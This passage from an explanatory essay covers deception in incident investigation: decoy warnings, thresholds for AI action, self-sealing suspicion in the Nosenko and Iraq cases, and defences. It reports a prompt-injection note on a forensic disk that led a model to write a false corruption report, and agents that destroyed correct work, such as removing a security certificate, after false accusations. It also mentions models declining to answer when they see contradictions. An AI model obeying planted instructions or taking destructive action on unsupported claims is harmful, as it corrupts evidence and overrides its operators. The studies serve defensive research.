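Where there were no decoys, the warning had no statistically significant effect. The warned group reported fewer successes and copied files less often, but groups this small can differ that much by chance. A comparison this small could also miss a real effect, so the result doesn't show that a false warning is harmless.

Some of the warned participants blamed deception that wasn't there. One wrote that the network "was filled with deception" and described spending most of the day on false leads. Another credited deception with preventing any successful attack. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that the warning did not have its full effect because the simulated network lacked the errors and odd settings that people could mistake for traps. If they are right, a warning may do more harm in a real investigation, where the logs are full of innocent oddities.

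The participants' own ratings also suggest that the warning had a weak influence. On a scale where 5 meant definite deception, those who were warned averaged 3.21 and the others 2.58, a difference that could be due to chance. The presence of real decoys raised the average from 2.19 to 3.60.

The warning changed behaviour more clearly when there were decoys. Warned participants aimed their main attack tool at twice as many decoys (3.4 on average, compared with 1.7) and set off the first decoy alarm after 12 minutes instead of 21. Some had gone looking for the deception. However, only 11 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of those without a warning.

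Only one participant correctly identified any honeypots, which are decoy computers set up as traps, and that person also mistook several real computers for fakes. "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot," the participant wrote.

Red teamers are an imperfect substitute for investigators. They can test a suspicious computer by trying to break in, while an investigator has to judge records of something that has already happened. The participants could also ignore a doubtful machine and attack another, but an investigator may have only one log that covers the theft. The participants faced no real consequences, and their false-alarm rate can't be calculated because they never had to classify every machine as real or fake. Language models may also respond to a warning differently than people do.

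### What a model may do alone

A model's stated confidence may carry no information about whether it is right, so comparing that confidence with the thresholds may not show which actions are justified. The models that Canale trained claimed 90% confidence whether they were right or wrong, so a 90% threshold would accept all of their answers and a 95% threshold would accept none. Canale suggests calculating confidence from the probability the model gives to its verdict, calibrated on alerts kept out of its training, but did not test this.

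A team can also base the probability on the model's record in tests. If a model flags 80% of incidents that contain planted evidence and 10% of those that don't, and one incident in 100 contains planted evidence, then a flagged incident has about a 7% chance of containing it, even when the model's stated confidence is 95%.

The team should also decide in advance what the model may do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes an "action envelope", a set of actions that an accountable person has approved and that the organisation can reverse within an acceptable time. The model takes these actions immediately and people review them later. Any other action needs approval first, and the model may not take it if there is no time to get approval. American guidance for industrial control systems already limits automatic containment to actions that operators have vetted, according to *Constrained-Action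 AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026).

The following rule combines such an envelope with the thresholds calculated earlier. A team with different costs would get different boundaries.

| Probability that the evidence is planted | What the model may do alone | What goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Record the deception hypothesis in one line and continue the ordinary investigation | Whatever the ordinary rules require |
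| 1% to 75% | Save copies of the doubtful records, request independent ones and see whether the conclusion survives without the doubtful records | Any accusation, and any decision to close the case while a useful check is outstanding |
| Above 75% | The same, and recommend setting the doubtful records aside | Whether to set them aside, postpone or lift containment, or name another culprit |

At every level of suspicion, the model may also use containment from the approved list, as long as it makes sense whether or not the evidence is planted. The model may never delete a record because the record looks false. Greater suspicion gives the model more reason to check and to alert someone, but no more authority to act, because an intruder may be trying to create that suspicion.

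Before a model takes a containment measure, it should make sure that somebody can undo it. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) proposes trying each measure on a simplified copy of the network and attaching a script that reverses it to the incident record. Somebody also needs the authority to use that script. In one exercise in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a model standing in for the team leader isolated the wrong network gateway. A second model found the right one and objected, but the first replied that it could not authorise a change of target. The final record still listed the wrong gateway.

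In the engineer's case, with a 17% probability that the traces were planted, the model could save copies of the logs and suspend the engineer's access to the design files, if the team had approved that step. It could also request the laptop backup, and if the list of copied files was missing, it would recommend setting aside the laptop files and the server log. A person would then decide whether to do so and what to tell the engineer.

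## Recognising suspicion that no evidence can correct

Thresholds for action are useful only if new evidence can lower the probability of deception as well as raise it. Some investigators reach a point where no evidence can lower it, because they assume that the deceiver planted any evidence against deception and hid any evidence that is missing. *ConspirED* (2025), which classifies traits of conspiracy thinking in short texts, calls this kind of reasoning "self-sealing".

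According to a satirical German theory, the city of Bielefeld does not exist. The theory's supporters have an answer to every objection, as *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) points out. If you say you have never been to Bielefeld, for example, they take this as confirmation that it might not exist. Serious investigators have reasoned in much the same way.

### Why the suspicion gains no support

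Bayes' rule gives the effect of any finding on the odds between deception and a rival explanation:

odds after = odds before × P(finding if deception) / P(finding if the rival is true)

If every possible finding is equally probable under the deception hypothesis and its rival, the ratio of the two probabilities is always 1, and no number of findings changes the odds. An investigator who began with a 1% probability of deception should still be at 1%, however well the deception story explains the findings.

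People who feel that such a story is growing stronger have usually counted some probability twice. In the case of the engineer who resigned, an investigator might assume that the intruder erased the missing administrator login, and so raise the probability of finding no login under the hypothesis from 15% to 90%. If the investigator left the probability of finding one at 85%, the two would add up to 175% instead of 100%.

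An investigator's probability before a check must equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If finding the login would have raised the probability of planted traces from 53% to 83%, not finding it must lower it. An investigator can therefore test a suspicion by asking what the opposite finding would have meant. If both findings would have counted as support, at least one of those judgments is wrong.

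An investigator can also stay wrong despite the evidence because they gave the true explanation zero probability at the start. *Noise, fake news, and tenacious Bayesians* (2021) notes that with two explanations, a prior of zero for one of them never changes. With three or more, people who have ruled out the true one tend to switch between the false ones, because the evidence keeps counting against whichever one they currently believe. An investigator who keeps changing suspects but never considers that the records might be genuine may have made this mistake.

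### Five tests of Yuri Nosenko

Yuri Nosenko, the KGB officer whose case led Heuer to look for a better method, first approached the CIA in Geneva in 1962 and defected in early 1964. He said he had seen the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, who had lived in the Soviet Union. He also said the KGB had never used Oswald. Another defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had already warned the CIA that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him.

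In *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987), Heuer sorted the arguments about Nosenko into five tests of good faith. They led to different verdicts.

| Test | Question | Verdict on Nosenko |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Would Moscow have gained by sending him? | Plant. Moscow wanted Washington to believe it had no part in the assassination |
| Anomalies | Does his story contain lies and contradictions? | Plant. He had exaggerated his rank and invented a telegram ordering him home |
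| Litmus test | Does he agree with a source already known to be good? | Plant if the source was Golitsyn, genuine if it was one of several others |
| Cost accounting | Did he reveal more than Moscow would have sacrificed? | Genuine. His information helped to expose microphones in the American embassy in Moscow and a sergeant who had sold secrets |
| Prediction | If he was a plant, what should come to light later? | Genuine. Later defectors supported him |

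Heuer concluded that Nosenko was genuine. A genuine defector could easily fail the tests that pointed to a plant. Moscow nearly always has a motive to deceive the CIA, and many defectors exaggerate their importance. Nosenko also had his own reason to invent the telegram, since he wanted the Americans to let him defect at once. His lies therefore didn't show that the KGB had sent him. An analyst who considered only "truthful defector" and "KGB plant" would have missed the possibility that he was a genuine defector who sometimes lied.

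The litmus test could make suspicion of Nosenko impossible to correct, because no witness could clear him if supporting him was enough to discredit the witness. Soviet sources who supported him did come under suspicion, partly for that reason. There was some reason to doubt them, as one had reportedly confirmed the telegram that Nosenko later admitted inventing.

The CIA held Nosenko for more than three years without trial, including more than two in a cell it had built for him. He never confessed to being a plant. The agency eventually accepted him as genuine, compensated him and employed him as a consultant.

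The agency's own work suffered too. An internal CIA study of the affair, *Impact of the "Monster Plot" on CIA's Positive Intelligence and CI Missions*, quotes an April 1966 letter from CIA officer Leonard McCoy complaining of the case's "morbid effect" on the collection of intelligence against the Soviet Union. In October 1968, the agency's Inspector General criticised the Soviet bloc division's work between 1964 and 1967, blaming its preoccupation with Nosenko and reporting that it had gained a reputation for "excessive pessimism". The dispute also affected careers. *Remembering Richards J Heuer* recounts that by 1975 Heuer feared his position on Nosenko would prevent his promotion in operations, and he moved to a unit that developed methods of analysis.

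Tennent Bagley, who had supervised the case, never accepted the verdict. In *Spy Wars* (2007), he argued that the KGB sent Nosenko to divert the CIA from Golitsyn's leads and protect its own agents. Bagley was defending his own record, but he also listed specific contradictions, and some of Nosenko's statements remain hard to reconcile. In 1979, a US House committee concluded that Nosenko had lied about Oswald, but it did not conclude that the KGB had sent him. The evidence, mainly the secrets he gave away and what later defectors said, better supports the view that he was genuine, though parts of his story could still be false.

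### Missing weapons in Iraq

American analysts had good reason to suspect Iraq of hiding weapons. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors found a nuclear programme much larger than American intelligence had believed, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons. In their joint estimate of October 2002, the American intelligence agencies stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and that they were seeing only part of Iraq's weapons efforts because Iraq was so active in hiding them.

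The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 2004 *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* found that the agencies shared the assumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. Analysts treated ambiguous information as evidence of those programmes and often ignored or played down evidence against them. The agencies had procedures for challenging such assumptions, including teams that argue the opposite case, but did not use them.

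In 2005, a presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction (the WMD Commission) reported that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof. They had asked for evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons, and had explained the lack of evidence that it did as successful concealment. The commission also described how agencies misread photographs of tanker trucks at Iraqi ammunition depots. Analysts thought the trucks supported chemical weapons, and that more sightings meant more activity. But satellites had begun photographing those sites more often, which would have produced more sightings even if nothing had changed.

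Inspectors are less likely to find weapons that are hidden, so the analysts were right to treat an empty site as only weak evidence that Iraq had none. They were wrong if they treated it as no evidence, or as evidence that the weapons existed. In an invented example, an analyst starts with a 90% probability that Iraq has hidden weapons. A round of inspections would find nothing 40% of the time if the weapons existed and 100% of the time if they did not. One unsuccessful round lowers the probability to 78%, and a second round, at new sites chosen independently, lowers it to 59%. If the analyst believes that Iraq can hide everything from every inspector, the probability stays at 90% but does not rise.

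Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out several hundred inspections before the invasion in March 2003. They found some banned missiles and empty chemical warheads but no active programme for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The American-led group that searched the country after the invasion concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Saddam Hussein had been bluffing about his weapons to deter Iran, not hiding them as the analysts suspected.

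### Making genuine evidence look forged

An adversary may only need to keep the investigator unsure. Daniel and colleagues distinguish this kind of deception from the kind that makes the target certain of something false. An unsure target may wait for more information or spread forces too thinly. Before the Allies invaded Sicily in 1943, the British suggested other plausible invasion sites around the Mediterranean and simulated two postponements of the fake invasions. German testimony suggests that this caused confusion about both the place and the time.

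An intruder can create similar doubt about a genuine log without changing it. Leaving a log-editing program on the server might be enough. If the investigator then discards the log, the intruder has got rid of true evidence that may have been too well protected to delete.

A guilty employee can also plant evidence of a frame-up. Suppose investigators would find a remote-control program on the suspect's laptop in 30% of frame-ups but only 2% of thefts by employees. Finding one would be strong evidence of a frame-up, with a likelihood ratio of 15. If one guilty employee in five installs such a program on purpose, investigators would find one in about 22% of thefts by employees, and the ratio would fall to 1.4.

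In 2003, a British jury acquitted Aaron Caffrey, a teenager accused of an attack that disrupted computers at the port of Houston. He said somebody else had taken control of his computer. The prosecution's expert found no trace of a program that could have done this, and Caffrey replied that it could have erased itself. Juries have to acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, so the verdict doesn't mean they believed him. But an investigator who accepted that answer every time could never attribute an attack to anybody.

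A language model that recognises a contradiction may also stop being useful, because it declines to answer. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026), which attacks web-searching models with forged documents, scores this response in a separate category. It would be enough for an intruder who only wants to delay an investigation.

### A false error report on the examiner's computer

Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) showed in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* how to cast doubt on a genuine disk. They connected a small language model to Autopsy, a program for examining copies of seized disks, and gave it a tool for writing files. A note on the disk contained a false statement that a check had found a fault in the copy, and an instruction to record the fault in the examiner's working folder. The model found a folder it could write to and created an error report there describing the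 copy as badly corrupted and its data as unreliable.

The note was a prompt injection because it contained instructions, but the file the model created contained only a false claim. That file was on the examiner's own computer, so a colleague could easily mistake it for the laboratory's error report and treat it as an independent channel, although its content came from the disk under examination.

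Of the experiments described here, this one is closest to a real investigation, because it used real forensic software and a note that a suspect could have left on a disk. But Breitinger and colleagues built the disk copy themselves with invented evidence, and they report a single run. The attack also works only if the examiner lets the model write files. In wider testing, it succeeded with several other small models, and their attacks worked less often on larger models. They did not test whether an examiner, or another model, would then discard the genuine evidence.

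A claim that a disk copy is corrupt is easy to check. When examiners copy a disk, they normally calculate a hash, a short code that changes if any of the data changes. They can calculate it again later and compare the two codes. If the codes match, the copy has not changed since they made it, though the suspect may have falsified files before then.

### Agents that accept a false accusation

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, studied language-model agents whose correct work was falsely blamed for faults. Their benchmark has 365 tasks, such as configuring a web service or handling financial calculations. In each, the agent's work is correct, and the agent has records that support it. Then a message or a file blames the work for a fault somewhere else. The evidence that would disprove the accusation is in a system the agent can't reach, so the agent should leave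 the work alone and ask for that evidence.

In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. The agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, removed the certificate after acknowledging that it had no replacement and that removal would stop secure connections to the site.

The 14 models damaged correct work in 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7) of runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 19.7% of runs, and in more than half of those it had first recognised the evidence for leaving the work alone. The models that acted on notices they had called untrustworthy similarly failed to follow their own judgment. Accusations were especially effective when they appeared in the project's own files, where the agent accepted them and made the damaging change in 39.7% of runs.

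An investigator who hears that a genuine log may be forged is in a similar position to these agents. Records support the log, the investigator cannot check the decisive fact, and the doubt may be false. But the agents had to repair something rather than explain an event, and their accusers called the work faulty, not forged. The experiment therefore measures how easily an agent gives up something correct in response to an unsupported claim, which is only one part of how an investigator might come to distrust a genuine log.

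### What to look for in a written investigation

A reviewer can check an investigation for four signs of suspicion that no evidence can correct, provided the investigator kept dated notes. A language model doing the investigating can keep such notes automatically.

| Sign | How to check for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The deception story grows to absorb each new finding | Compare its current wording with the first version | Limit the number of added assumptions, and lower the probability for each one |
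| No prediction is at risk | Look for a result that the investigator said in advance would count against deception | Fix the predictions and their probabilities before each check |
| The supposed deceiver needs ever more access | Compare the access the story now requires with the map of write access | Require a method, a time and an independent test for every new claim of access |
| No result would close the question | Ask which finding would end the inquiry | Agree on a stopping rule, and give the records to a second reader without the deception prompt |

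Good explanations also change as evidence arrives, so the first sign alone does not show that a suspicion is beyond correction. What matters is whether the investigator treats the explanation as less probable when it requires a new assumption. Suppose that one in ten intruders who framed the engineer could also have erased entries on the log server, and that one in ten of those could have altered the backups as well. The table follows the engineer's case through two disappointing results, with the other probabilities unchanged. In the middle column, the investigator counts these abilities as rare. In the last column, the investigator assumes the intruder had them whenever they are needed to explain a result.

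| After this finding | Planted traces, with access counted as rare | Planted traces, with access assumed |
|---|---|---|
| The first four records | 53% | 53% |
| The log server holds no unfamiliar administrator login | 24% | 55% |
| The evening backup contains the list of copied files | 7% | 55% |

In the middle column, two failed predictions have made a frame-up unlikely, though the more capable intruder remains possible, while in the last column the same failures have made no difference. A team could also limit how many assumptions can be added, for example by treating the story as a new hypothesis that needs a new prior after two additions. The number is arbitrary, but the limit is meant to make somebody notice how much the story has changed.

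For claims about access, *Witnessd* (2026) usefully requires an allegation of tampering to name a concrete method and a limited period, imply a level of access, and be independently testable. A claim that someone with access to a particular computer set its clock back between 14:00 and 14:47 meets this standard, because other records from those 47 minutes can confirm or refute it, but "the document could have been backdated" does not. The standard also protects genuine evidence from an adversary who spreads vague doubt.

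The team can base a stopping rule on its thresholds for action. It closes the question when no available check could change what it would do, and reopens it only for a record from an independent channel that it has not yet examined. The report then states the remaining probability of deception, such as the 7% in the table, which is more honest than declaring the deception disproved.

The second reader is a fresh copy of the model that receives the same records without the deception prompt or the first reader's conclusions. If it attributes an odd timestamp to a slow clock, the first reader has to explain why forgery is more likely. The second reader shouldn't have a veto, because without the prompt it may miss evidence that really was planted. It can only show how much of the suspicion came from the prompt, and it can't detect a forgery that fits the records perfectly.

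### Which remedies researchers have tested

The best-tested remedy is asking a model to try to refute its own guess. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and tries to find the rule behind them by proposing other sets and hearing whether they fit. Many people who guess "even numbers going up by two" keep proposing sets such as 8, 10 and 12, which fit both their guess and the true rule, any three rising numbers.

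Language models made the same mistake. Jhaveri and colleagues tried two prompts that encourage riskier tests. One asked the model for a set opposite to the last in some respect, and the other asked it to work out both the rule and its complement. The researchers report that such prompts raised the average share of rules discovered from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the results for the six models that reasoned at length before answering. In the five tests of models that answered directly, the first prompt raised the average from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%.

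Fixing predictions in advance has a similar purpose, so these results are encouraging, at least for models that reason at length. But answers in the game are always true, so a player can't dismiss an unwelcome "no" as the work of a deceiver, the way a self-sealing investigator does.

Mao and colleagues tested three remedies with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. A written rule requiring new evidence that the agent could check before it reversed any verified work cut the rate of damage from 41.9% to 13.2%. A program that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence, or a user reconfirmed the action, cut it to 11.9%. A version that stepped in only when the agent appeared to be giving way to the accusation or ignoring the evidence cut it to 10.8%. However, every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that refused all corrections would have scored perfectly. We don't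 know how often these remedies would have protected work that really was faulty.

Breitinger and colleagues tested only one of the remedies they propose, giving the model access to independent evidence. In another of their demonstrations, a note on the disk described two photographs of rhinoceroses as pictures of a triceratops, and a model that could not view the photographs accepted this. When they let two models view the photographs, one pointed out that the note was wrong, but the other did not change its answer.

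Some evidence suggests that specific facts can move even committed human believers. In one study in *Just the Facts* (2026), a language model talked with people about a conspiracy theory they believed and offered evidence against it. Of those who began above the midpoint of the belief scale, 23% ended below it. Some suspicions that look self-sealing may therefore persist because nobody has answered them in detail. But most of these people stayed at or above the midpoint, so an investigator can't count on a detailed answer to correct a suspicion.

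Nobody seems to have tested a limit on added assumptions, a stopping rule or a second reader that isn't given the deception prompt on a language model that investigates incidents. The closest result for the second reader is discouraging, because the verifier that Becker and colleagues added to their debates never raised accuracy. However, that verifier joined late, while the second reader starts from the records alone. A team could add such a reader to its own test of planted and genuine cases and count the false alarms it prevents and the planted records it wrongly clears.
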